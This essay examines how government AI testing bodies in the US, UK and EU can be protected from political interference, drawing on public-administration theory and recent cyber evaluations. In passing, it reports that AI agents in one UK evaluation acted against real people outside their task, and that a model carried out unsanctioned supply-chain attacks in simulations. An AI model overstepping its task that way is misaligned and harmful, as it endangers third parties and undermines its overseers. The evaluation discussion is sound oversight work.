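# Keeping government AI evaluators independent of the executive that funds them

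## What government AI evaluators do and whom they answer to

Several governments run bodies that test advanced AI models, often before developers release them. The testers check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a company's network or explaining how to make a biological weapon, and how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. A government unit that does this work is an evaluation body, whether or not it can also regulate developers. Its staff are public employees. They answer to presidents, ministers and legislatures, who often have some reason to prefer one test result to another.

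The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and its present name follows an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, described a body with no permanent head that had stopped publishing its research. Someone had also recently asked its officials to report informally to an office of the White House. (That last point rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously. A month earlier CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed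 a similar story, about three senior officials.)

The Associated Press found opposite reactions to this. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president would give evaluators more prominence and perhaps more money. The subject is hard largely because both groups could be right.

A political principal is an elected or appointed official, or a legislature, with authority over an evaluation body's money, staff or remit. CAISI's principals include the president, the commerce secretary and Congress. Insulation is any rule or arrangement, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish by a set date, that makes it harder for a principal to change technical findings or punish the people who make them. Politicisation means replacing professional criteria with political ones when choosing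 staff, tests, findings or what to publish.

A minister can give evaluators many orders without politicising their work. Setting priorities is part of a minister's job, so a minister may tell them to study cyberattacks before bioweapons. But picking an easy test so that a domestic company's model will pass politicises the work.

### One test from start to finish

Every evaluation has six steps, together called the evaluation chain: choosing what to test, getting access to the model, testing it, interpreting the results, publishing them, and using them in a decision. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) completed all six in 2026 for a test named Zero Energy, and a determined politician could have changed the outcome at any step.

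The choice of test goes back to April 2026, when UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, on cyber ranges. These are simulated company networks that the model has to attack. One range takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that undefended ranges would soon not be enough to distinguish between the strongest models, and that it would have to build defended ones. Zero Energy, a defended range, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and unlike its predecessors it contains no deliberately planted way in. A US security company, SpecterOps, helped to build it, and the National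 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, helped to review the design. A principal who wanted fewer awkward findings could have moved the staff to other work during those five months. That is probably the least noticeable way to interfere, because outsiders would not notice that a test was missing.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so it needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. OpenAI gave it a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested from 10 to 13 November with the cyber safeguards switched off. The government can help the institute get this kind of access or make it harder. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and has asked AI companies to work with the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Another prime minister might leave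 the evaluators to negotiate alone, or give up their access in exchange for something the government wanted more.

In the test, the evaluators put each model on a machine connected to the simulated network but gave it no login for that network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the task as recovering the stored, scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the company's research systems. The models received no guidance beyond this objective. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and cost $168.

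For a different set of cyber tasks, UK AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. The median winning run on Zero Energy used about 29 times that allowance, and the fastest run, which cost $50, must also have used far more than 2.5 million tokens. Anyone who wanted a reassuring result could probably have had one by imposing the smaller budget, and most readers of the report would have taken the change for a technical detail.

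Testing can also stop. In August UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three things it would fix before restarting, including internet access and live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made the changes by 1 October and could resume most of the work. An executive hostile to testing could cite such an accident as a respectable reason to end it permanently. Because AISI had published its conditions for restarting, an indefinite halt would have been harder to explain.

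Interpretation left even more room, because the Zero Energy results support both an alarming summary and a reassuring one. Two models broke into a hardened network, by a route nobody had planted, in every attempt they got to finish. But no human defenders were watching the network, and the evaluators had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. A setup error had also given the models more access to internal systems than the evaluators intended; Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's admission that they began from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on. A press office could mislead people in either direction without changing any numbers,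 by choosing which of these facts to put in the first paragraph.

UK AISI published its findings on Tuesday 1 December, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham had received them before he spoke about AI control the previous day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. He also had a letter about the wider risks, dated 29 November, from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. He quoted it to a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. The prime minister therefore saw the material before the public did and had a say in when some of it was released. The institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, according to an Indian Express profile from earlier in 2026. There are good security reasons for this, but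 outsiders can't tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

In the last step, governments use the evaluators' findings. The NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch vulnerabilities within hours. Burnham drew on the letter to argue for an international agreement on AI at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. A principal can also ignore the evaluators. CAISSI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the US government forced the model offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* judged that CAISSI's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

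There is no public sign that British ministers tampered with any of this. When Burnham read out the institute's conclusion that AI might outrun human control, he kept its hedge, "though remain highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). But the episode is weak evidence that UK AISI is well insulated, because the findings suited Burnham, who was about to tell Parliament that AI needed guardrails. A finding that the prime minister did not want would be a better test.

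### The American, British and European bodies

| Body | Parent | Founded | Approximate staff | Regulatory powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department | 2023 | About 30 or fewer (inferred) | None |
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | About 100 | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | More than 125 (2025) | Yes, over general-purpose AI models |

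The staff numbers are rough, and they count all employees. The European figure in particular includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers. The British figure comes from The Indian Express. The American figure is inferred from Transformer, which put UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. That would leave CAISI with roughly 30 people.

The "parent" column matters most for independence. CAISSI sits inside NIST, the government's measurement and standards laboratory, and NIST's head is also CAISSI's acting director. The Associated Press therefore overstated CAISSI's independence when it called it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of its department, so it is part of the ministry, not a separate agency.

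The EU AI Office has stronger powers over companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office exercises these powers as a department of the Commission, so it answers to the commissioners, who are political appointees with an industrial policy of their own. Its powers over companies do nothing to stop a commissioner from pressuring its staff.

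### Why governments care how the results come out

A government that promotes its AI industry has a reason to dislike bad news about that industry's products. The US administration says on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race and intends to win it, and lists the export of American AI, "from chips to models to standards", among its main policies. The department that houses CAISSI exists to promote economic growth. If CAISSI announced that a leading American model was unsafe, foreign buyers would also hear the news, which could hurt exports.

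Governments also use these models. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a programme in which 15 federal agencies work with industry and the national laboratories to do science with AI. An agency that relies on a model will suffer from its flaws, so it wants testers to find them, but it is much less keen for them to announce that the system it has just adopted is insecure. Such a government would probably want the testing to be honest but the results to stay private.

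The incentive reverses when the government is in a dispute with a developer, because it may then welcome a harsh finding. In April 2026 the White House removed the head of CAISSI, who had previously worked at Anthropic, four days into the job. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Politicisation, or even a plausible suspicion of it, makes true findings less credible too. If CAISSI then found a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, many people would suspect that the evaluators had written what their superiors wanted to read, even if the flaw were real.

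In autumn 2026 Trump had the heads of the largest AI companies sign a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments, including internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by each company's board. He called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. If a government tester found a dangerous capability that all these checks had missed, the finding would count against the president's policy as well as the company.

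Until recently, Burnham's government in Britain followed a looser AI policy than the rest of Europe, according to Fischer-Nielsen (2026) in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*. The prime minister now wants a G20 agreement on AI safety and is offering UK AISI's expertise to other countries, which gives him an interest in findings that sound urgent. Trump, by contrast, has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Knowing that politicians control an evaluation body is therefore not enough to tell which way its results will lean, and the direction can change within months.

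### Pressure from the executive and pressure from companies

AI developers, like ministers, have a stake in the results. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two developers would not let UK AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. OpenAI still gave the institute some access. The institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra before release, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But an evaluator that depends on developers for access has a reason to soften its criticism of their models. AI companies also compete with the institute for staff. Apart from its senior leaders, people at UK AISI earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar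 packages from AI companies to work there.

The executive can put pressure on evaluators through their budget, jobs and instructions. Companies do so mainly through access, information and the prospect of a better-paid job, which calls for different protections. For example, a fixed term for the director does not help when a developer declines to hand over a model, nor does a legal right to test every model help when a minister forbids publication.

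Independence from ministers can conflict with influence over developers. UK AISI cannot compel anybody, so a phone call from the prime minister is some of the best leverage it has over a developer, and an institute further from ministers might lose that support. Companies sometimes want stronger evaluators too. OpenAI, for example, has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

The hardest cases to classify are those in which a company gets its way by persuading a politician. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared this when they spoke of findings muted in deference to the industry. The company would want the findings muted, but someone with authority over the evaluators' money and jobs would give the order. It makes sense to count that as pressure from the executive, because only insulation from the executive could stop it.

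## Neutral competence and responsive competence

Protecting evaluators from ministers makes sense only if ministers could spoil something the evaluators do. Scholars of American government have debated what that is since the 1950s, mostly by contrasting two ideals. Neutral competence means doing expert work by professional standards, equally well for whichever party governs. Responsive competence means using expertise to advance the aims of the leaders now in office. Both require skill, and even the country's best tester of AI models could be responsive, using that skill to help the president win an argument.

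The standard account of neutral competence is Kaufman (1956), *Emerging Conflicts in the Doctrines of Public Administration*, which argued that Americans had designed and run their administrative institutions to pursue three values, one after another: representativeness, neutral competence and executive leadership. Representativeness put legislatures and elected officials in charge, and in the 19th century the winning party also gave government jobs to its supporters. Reformers wanted competent staff who did not owe their jobs to a party, and the Pendleton Act of 1883 began to fill federal posts on merit. Scattered agencies were hard to coordinate, so later reformers tried to strengthen presidents and governors. No value ever replaced the others. *Administrative Decentralization and Political Power* (Kaufman, 1969) pointed out that party influence was still strong after a century of efforts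 to promote competing values.

Kaufman defined neutral competence as the ability to do the work of government expertly and "according to explicit, objective standards rather than to personal or party or other obligations". Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, notes that this combines two separate ideas, professional skill and the absence of political involvement. An evaluation body can have one without the other. For example, a small, non-partisan office that cannot afford good engineers is neutral but not very competent, and insulating it further from the executive will not make it more competent.

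Most of the early reformers did not think that they were limiting democracy. They argued, according to Kaufman, that better administration would give elected officials more control over policy. The same argument works for AI testing: a minister who wants to keep dangerous models off the market needs to know which ones are dangerous, and so does a minister who wants to sell them abroad. (Some reformers had lost faith in popular rule altogether and wanted government by a talented elite. Insulated experts still attract that suspicion.)

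Kaufman's definition is about how officials work, while the political scientist Hugh Heclo, in a 1975 article on the president's budget office, was more interested in how they treat politicians. An essay from the Cato Institute quotes his definition of neutrality: "giving one's cooperation and best independent judgment of the issues to partisan bosses", while staying uncommitted enough to do the same for their successors. An official would usually act the same way under either definition, but might act differently when a politician dislikes a result.

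### Three readings of neutrality

Suppose government testers find that a model from a leading domestic developer can break into company networks. A minister was going to announce next week that the civil service will adopt this model. Annoyed, the minister asks the testers to rerun the test with a smaller token budget, which will make the model look weaker. What would a neutral official do?

Some people take neutrality to mean silence about policy. Rudalevige recounts in *The instruments with which to work* that Charles Dawes, the first director of the US Bureau of the Budget, boasted that his staff were like a ship's stokers, who work below deck and leave the steering to others. A tester who thought like this would hand over the result, offer no opinion on whether to adopt the model, and keep quiet if the minister announced the adoption without mentioning the break-ins. The tester would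 probably also run the smaller test as asked, because staying silent about policy gives no reason to refuse an instruction about tokens.

Heclo's definition requires equal service to any government. A tester who follows it would tell the minister privately that adopting the model looks unwise, explain why, and then help carry out the decision if the minister went ahead. Officials can check for bias by asking themselves whether they would do the same for the opposition. This would expose a tester who favours one party, but not one who would narrow the test for anybody who asked. Only Heclo's requirement of "independent judgment" rules that out, and he doesn't specify what that judgment should be based on.

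Kaufman's "explicit, objective standards" suggest loyalty to professional method. On this reading, the tester may agree to run the smaller test, but reports both results and explains why the second is lower. If the minister then tells parliament that the model passed, the tester corrects the record, in public if necessary, because the minister is wrong about the test. Professional method does not settle whether to adopt the model.

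Loyalty to method protects the finding best, but its weakness is that professions have habits of thought. The Cato Institute essay acknowledges that economists' shared training inclines them to favour markets, and that people who disagree would laugh at the idea that economists are neutral. AI testers probably have a shared inclination too, because people who choose a career looking for dangerous capabilities are likely to consider them more important than the average voter does.

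The readings can be combined. For the same essay, its author interviewed 50 officials at four agencies. The economists at the Congressional Budget Office and at the Economic Research Service, a branch of the Department of Agriculture, were loyal to method and silent about policy. They analysed several policy options but never recommended one. They regarded political interference with a report's content as forbidden, but accepted that politicians might ignore the report. The author chose agencies known for standing apart from politics, and says that few other federal officials hold this view so sincerely. The interviews therefore show that officials can aspire to the combination, but not that it is common or that it survives a determined attack.

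Evaluation bodies will find it harder than economists do to stay silent on policy. An estimate of a farm subsidy's cost can leave the reader undecided, but "this model can break into your network" already sounds like advice. UK AISI's directors went further in their letter to Burnham about the wider risks from AI. Strict silence would forbid that letter, but equal service permits it as long as they would have sent the same one to a prime minister who did not want it. The most workable rule seems to be that testers follow professional method when they report results, give any minister frank advice in private, and leave public argument about policy to politicians.

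### Moe's case for responsiveness

Presidents often want something other than neutrality, and the political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politicized Presidency* (1985) that they have good reasons. Two readers' summaries of his chapter, Wikisum's *Moe. 1985. The politicized presidency* and *Moe* (2010), break the argument into steps, and their account agrees with the shorter one that Wolf (1999), in *Neutral and Responsive Competence*, gives:

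1. Voters, opinion leaders and historians judge presidents by how well they seem to lead the government as a whole.
2. People expect far more of presidents than the constitutional powers of the office allow them to deliver.
3. Presidents therefore need help from the rest of the government. They value competence in an agency, but what they depend on is responsiveness, because an able agency that works slowly or towards other ends does not help them.
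4. They can rarely redesign agencies to make them more responsive. Congress and the bureaucracy resist, and a president has little time.
5. Two tools are within easier reach. Presidents can centralise, by moving decisions into the White House, and they can politicise, by using their power of appointment to put loyal people into the agencies.

It follows that presidents of either party will centralise and politicise, and that a change of president will not stop them. Moe traced both practices from Franklin Roosevelt to Reagan and saw them becoming more aggressive. He also thought that the critics had forgotten to count the cost of the alternative, since a neutral bureaucracy could leave the country with a weak president. (When Moe writes of politicisation he means loyal appointments. These may lead to altered findings, but they needn't.)

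The recent history of CAISSI fits the argument fairly well. Removing its head was a use of the appointment power, and asking its officials to report informally to a White House office was centralisation. But two events are a weak test, and the administration's dislike of Anthropic may explain the removal just as well.

Moe's fifth step is open to dispute. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*, argues that presidents often make political appointments to reward supporters, and that filling an agency with such people can make it harder to control. William Howell, who has written several books with Moe, accepts in a 2026 Statecraft interview, *The Strongman Presidency*, that appointments increase control, but says that presidents may lose expertise as a result. In the same interview, Moe describes the two tools much as he did in 1985, but he is far more worried about where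 they have led and now regards the expanded presidency, in the wrong hands, as a threat to democracy.

The third step has a gap that matters more for AI testing. An agency can be responsive in the questions it takes up or in the answers it gives. A president needs the first kind of responsiveness. If foreign hackers start using a new model, the White House will want to know within days what the model can do, and testers who insist on finishing an unrelated two-year study are no use. But Moe's premises give the president no reason to want a wrong answer in private. If presidents take the blame for everything the government does, they'll take the blame for a cyberattack that their own testers had been told to overlook. A wrong answer can still be useful in public, because the first premise concerns how well presidents *seem* to lead, and a comforting result helps them seem to lead well, at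 least until something goes wrong.

A president's plans also affect how much responsiveness he or she wants. Rourke, in *Responsiveness and Neutral Competence in American Bureaucracy* (1992), observed that neutral competence has appealed most to presidents who did not see themselves as great agents of change. Lyndon Johnson's ambitious War on Poverty, for example, gave the neutral bureaucracy only a secondary role. According to the Cato Institute essay, reforming presidents, typically Democrats, worried that neutral officials would be passive, while Republican presidents suspected the experts of favouring programmes that Republicans wanted to cut. If Rourke is right, neither Trump, who wants to win a technological race, nor Burnham, who wants an international agreement, is naturally inclined to support neutral testers.

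Joel Aberbach and Bert Rockman posed the choice in the title of a 1994 article, *Civil Servants and Policymakers: Neutral or Responsive Competence?* In a large 1981 study of politicians and senior officials in several Western democracies, they and Robert Putnam thought that the two groups were becoming more alike. By 1988, Overeem reports, they had conceded that true hybrids of the two were very rare. Officials helped to make policy almost everywhere but still saw their job as different from a politician's. Overeem warns that research based on interviews captures the norms people profess better than what they do. But professed norms matter here, because a tester who believes that altering a result is wrong is harder to pressure.

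*Reforming the Bureaucracy*, the opening chapter of a later book by Aberbach and Rockman, describes three decades of conflict over the American executive, starting with the Nixon administration's attempt to tighten its control. The administration had a "responsiveness program". "Responsiveness" had become the name of one side in a political fight, which is a good reason to ask, whenever it is used, who is supposed to respond to whom, and about what.

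### The Bureau of the Budget, 1939 to 1948

Moe drew much of his evidence from the Bureau of the Budget. The Bureau, founded in 1921, prepared the president's spending plans, and in 1970 it became the Office of Management and Budget. It had a reputation for neutral competence. According to Moe, this was the problem, because the Bureau existed to save money and modern presidents wanted to spend it. Roosevelt and Truman put up with the Bureau because they had no alternative. Kennedy and Johnson often worked around it, and Nixon and Reagan took it over by appointing partisans to its top posts.

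Wolf found that the Bureau had high levels of both kinds of competence from 1939 to 1948, when on Moe's account the presidents were frustrated but stuck. If an agency really had to choose between the two, the strain should have been visible in those years. Roosevelt and Truman found the Bureau useful, so they enlarged it, gave it more authority and regularly asked its professionals for advice on policy as well as administration. Wolf saw no sign that its neutrality suffered.

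Other evidence from the period mostly supports him. The Bureau grew from 45 employees in 1939 to about 600 in 1945, according to Pfiffner, in *OMB*, and presidents do not usually expand an office that obstructs them so greatly. Roosevelt also made sure that career officials dominated it, as Rudalevige describes. James Rowe, one of Roosevelt's assistants, worked alongside the Bureau on bills awaiting the president's signature. Roosevelt told Rowe to look after the political interests of the president while the Bureau looked after the interests of the presidency, and added that these were not the same thing. A Bureau veteran heard this story from Rowe and told it to Hess (1971), in *Dr. Harold Seidman Oral History Interview*.

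The Bureau won favour without agreeing with everybody. Harold Smith, its director from 1939 to 1946, had his plans for war production, food and manpower repeatedly ignored. Time's wartime profile *The General Manager* estimated that Roosevelt sooner or later accepted about 60% of his recommendations. *Presidential Management and Budgeting from War to Peace* (Lee, 2022) records similar disagreements under Truman. Smith advised him not to sign an order putting Public Health Service doctors under military discipline, but Truman signed it. When Smith held up another order, on the intelligence services, and later apologised, Truman told him that the argument would improve the final version. Smith objected before a decision and helped afterwards, which is very close to what Heclo described.

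But Lee also found evidence that doesn't fit the picture of a neutral office. Smith advised Truman on how to handle Congress, and defended the administration's economic policy in magazines and before business audiences. In May 1946 he asked Truman to approve a speech promising a balanced budget. He explained that the promise would be effective if it came before the election campaigns began, from a budget director whom people regarded as non-political. His reputation for neutrality had become politically useful to the president. Smith may well have believed the forecast, so perhaps he stayed loyal to professional method, but he was not silent about policy. Politicians could use an evaluation body in the same way, by sending its director to reassure the public in the week before a vote.

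If neutrality and responsiveness coexisted at the Bureau for nearly a decade, presidents do not always have to sacrifice one to get the other. The Bureau is a strong counterexample because Moe himself relied on it. But a single case can't show how often the two coexist, and conditions in the 1940s were unusual. Pfiffner notes that the Bureau had almost a monopoly on management expertise in the federal government, the White House staff was tiny, Smith had Roosevelt's confidence, and the country was at war. Kennedy and Johnson later concluded that the Bureau lacked the creative energy they needed, and by 1970 the White House staff, at 586, was larger than the Bureau. Over the longer period, events went roughly as Moe's theory would predict.

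Roosevelt and Truman were also both Democrats, so the years Wolf studied can't show whether the Bureau would have served a Republican equally well. Eisenhower's arrival in 1953 tested that. The civil service as a whole served him badly enough that by 1956, according to *Gaus Lecturer Kaufman Predicts Struggle Within Public Administration*, officials' opposition to his programmes had shown that neutral competence and executive leadership could conflict. The Bureau seems to have done better, and its record across the change of party is better evidence of equal service than anything from the 1940s. Roger Jones, a career official, ran its legislative clearance, the check on whether agencies' proposed laws fit the president's programme, from 1949 to 1957. He kept the job under presidents of both parties, as Pfiffner shows, and he and his successor made most of the final decisions themselves.

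Evaluation bodies are in a weaker position than the Bureau was. Roosevelt could ignore 40% of Smith's advice with little political damage because most of it was confidential, whereas ignoring a published test result embarrasses a president. A president who dislikes what CAISI says about a model can also ask the developer for a second opinion. I expect both differences to make it harder to sustain the combination of neutral and responsive competence that Wolf found.

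### Which steps can be neutral

The Bureau's record suggests a simple division of labour, in which politicians choose the questions and experts find the answers. Critics, whose arguments Overeem reviews, had attacked this division long before anyone tested an AI model. In 1933 Luther Gulick pointed out that any official who has discretion is bound to make policy with it. Paul Appleby added in 1949 that people simply call a decision "policy" when someone at their own level or above makes it. As an issue becomes controversial, it moves up the hierarchy and more people call it policy. This describes a token budget well, since it is considered a technical detail until a minister notices how it affects the result.

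Overeem replies that politics and administration can overlap without being the same thing. Herbert Simon's distinction between questions of fact and questions of value is more useful. Most steps of the evaluation chain involve both, so dividing each step works better than assigning whole steps to one side or the other. The table shows this division for the 32-step network attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

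| Step | Question for the evaluators | Question for the minister | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Could models soon carry out this attack? | Which harms should the country worry about most? | Mixed |
| Getting access | Does this version of the model allow a valid test? | How hard should the government press the developer? | Mixed |
| Testing | Did the model complete all 32 steps? | None | Technical |
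| Interpreting | What success rates are consistent with 3 out of 10? | Is a false alarm worse than a missed danger? | Mixed |
| Publishing | Is the account accurate? | How much openness is worth giving up for security? | Mixed |
| Using the result | How would each option change the risk? | How much risk is acceptable? | Political |

Running and scoring the test can be neutral in a fairly strong sense. If the whole team were replaced with equally skilled people who vote the other way, they would read the same logs and, apart from chance, count the same number of successes. They would still have to choose how many attempts to allow, whether to count a run that crashed, and so on. Evaluators can make these choices on technical grounds if they make them before they see any results and know which choice helps whom.

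Choosing which threat to test is different because it needs both engineers and an elected minister. UK AISI tested an attack on a company network, but the same staff could have worked on biological weapons or fraud against pensioners. Engineers can say which of these a model is close to being able to do, but they have no special knowledge of which the public most wants to prevent. A minister has a better claim to decide that. However, a minister with complete control over the list of threats can keep an awkward one off it.

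The mixing of fact and value is clearest in the threshold, the result at which a government will act. Suppose the government has said that it will demand extra safeguards for any model that completes the attack at least half the time. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 out of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model that really succeeds half the time would score 3 or fewer out of 10 in about 17% of such tests. So the measured success rate is below the threshold, but the true rate could be above it.

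Any competent statistician, whatever their politics, would get these numbers. Deciding whether to require the safeguards also takes a value judgment about whether it is worse to burden a harmless product or to miss a dangerous one. A government that presumes a model safe until a test proves otherwise would leave this one alone, while one that presumes danger until a test rules it out would demand the safeguards. Evaluators can make this judgment matter less by running more attempts. If the model had succeeded in 30 out of 100 attempts, the interval would have been about 21% to 40%, and both governments would have agreed that it fell short of the threshold.

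The evaluators should also tell the minister that the threshold is a poor one, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and failures alert nobody, ten attempts give the attacker a 97% chance of getting in at least once. A threshold of "half the time" would therefore let through a model that is nearly certain to succeed if the attacker keeps trying. The minister needs this information to set a sensible threshold, but how much risk to accept also depends on what the model is good for and who would bear the harm.

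That last judgment belongs to politicians. The Cato Institute essay argues that "follow the science" is empty advice when science has no normative answer. A minister may read that the model breaks into networks, decide that its benefits to medicine or industry are worth the danger, and allow its release. If the evaluators think this reckless, they should tell the minister, but all three readings of neutrality require them to accept the decision. Accepting the risk is a political decision, which the minister can defend in parliament and lose an election over. But the minister has no authority over what the test found, and ordering the testers to report that they found no risk would be politicisation.

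## Why protection encourages expertise, and its price

Even if a minister never interferes with test results, they are only useful if the testers are skilled. Political scientists have modelled how an agency's independence affects its expertise, and they generally find that protection has a drawback, because officials who are freer to use their knowledge are also freer to pursue their own aims. These models describe agencies that make policy, so they need some adjustment before they fit a body that only tests AI models.

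### Technical error and drift

Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, modelled a coalition of legislators deciding how an agency will work. They want its decisions to be technically sound and to balance competing interests as they intended. These aims conflict in practice, because procedures that let specialists follow the evidence also let them drift from what the legislators wanted, while tighter control produces little new information about what a policy will do. The legislators can adjust how independent the agency is and what preferences it is likely to have.

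Some invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Let *a* be the agency's independence, where 0 means that politicians control everything and 1 means that they have no influence at all. Suppose that technical mistakes do harm of 9(1 − *a*)², and that officials who follow their own preferences do harm of 3*a*². The total loss is then

9(1 − *a*)² + 3*a*²

Its derivative is −18(1 − *a*) + 6*a*, which is zero at *a* = 0.75, so that is the best degree of independence. If the task is closer to pure measurement, officials have fewer chances to follow their preferences. If this reduces the second term to *a*², the best *a* rises to 0.9.

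| Independence (*a*) | Harm from technical error | Total loss if drift costs 3*a*² | Total loss if drift costs *a*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.52 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The steps of the evaluation chain therefore need different amounts of independence. Scoring a test is close to pure measurement, but drift would do more harm in choosing which threats to test for. If that harm were 9*a*², the best *a* for that step would be only 0.5.

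The squared terms in this example guarantee an answer between the extremes. Bawn found that, despite the trade-off, the best design can also be at either extreme, with maximum competence or maximum control, depending on how uncertain legislators are about the technical facts and the politics. For instance, a loss of 9(1 − *a*) + 3*a* is lowest at complete independence.

Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that moderate insulation benefits a majority of voters even if agencies have no special knowledge and politicians are more responsive to voters than agencies are. In another invented example, the typical voter wants a policy at 0, governments alternate between −4 and +4, and officials always want 5. If the outcome is a weighted average of the government's and the officials' positions, with weight *a* on the officials, its mean squared distance from what the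 voter wants is 16(1 − *a*)² + 25*a*², which is smallest when *a* is about 0.39. The officials are further from the voter than either government is, but giving them some weight reduces the swings in policy. In AI testing, the swings might come from each new government rebuilding the test programme around the threat that concerns it most.

All of this is hard to measure, because outsiders rarely know what an agency's staff prefer or which option was technically best. Anderson and Potoski (2016), in *Agency Structure and the Distribution of Federal Spending*, avoided this problem by studying grants and similar awards by 68 US federal agencies from 1983 to 2002. If independence shields an agency from politicians, its spending should respond less to politicians' circumstances, such as a close election in a particular district. They found no such difference between independent agencies and others.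 But independent agencies' spending varied more around the level that politics and other observable factors predicted, which suggests that their officials had a wider range of options.

The study can't show whether officials used this extra discretion to make better decisions or to fund their favourite causes. Awarding grants is also very different from scoring tests. Still, the study is a warning that a formally independent structure may give staff more discretion without making them less responsive to politicians.

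### Why officials bother to learn

Most of the older models simply assume that agencies know more than politicians, as Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, points out in a review of the field. But officials have to acquire that knowledge, which takes time and effort, and they may not think it worthwhile. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, built a model of this decision. It has two periods and works as follows:

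1. A legislature decides how much discretion to give a new official. The outcome of any policy depends partly on circumstances that only an expert can read.
2. The official decides whether to pay the cost of becoming an expert, and then makes policy within the limits that the legislature has set.
3. The official can now leave for a better-paid job outside government or try to stay. Someone who tries to stay succeeds with probability *p*, which represents the security of tenure.
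4. If the official stays, the legislature sets a new level of discretion, knowing whether he or she became an expert.

Some officials, whom Gailmard and Patty call slackers, care only about pay and effort. Others, the zealots, also care about what the policy is. (A zealot in this sense need not be a fanatic.) Slackers always leave for the better-paid job, so they have no reason to learn anything that is useful only in government. A zealot will learn and try to stay if

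(1 − *pz*)*G* + *p*(*H* − *d*) > *c*

where *c* is the cost of learning, *z* is the proportion of zealots among potential officials, and *d* is the pay that the official gives up by staying. *G* is what a zealot gains in one period from making policy with knowledge instead of guesswork, at a newcomer's level of discretion. *H* is how much more a zealot values making policy as a trusted expert than leaving it to an untrained newcomer.

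The model assumes that *G* is less than *c*, so one period of work never makes up for the cost of learning. If *p* is zero, so that nobody can stay, the condition becomes *G* > *c* and fails. A zealot will accept a higher cost when the job is more secure. Besides security, the official needs the prospect of more control over policy, which the legislature provides because an expert makes better use of discretion.

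Testers without regulatory powers don't make policy, so the closest equivalent of discretion is influence on other people's decisions. A simplified condition for them is that an official learns a costly skill if

(chance that the findings are used) × (yearly value) × (expected years in post) > cost

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance is 0.8, the yearly value is 3 and the cost is 6. An official who expects to stay for four years gets 0.8 × 3 × 4 = 9.6, which is more than the cost. An official on a two-year posting gets only 4.8, and so won't learn the skill. The break-even point is two and a half years.

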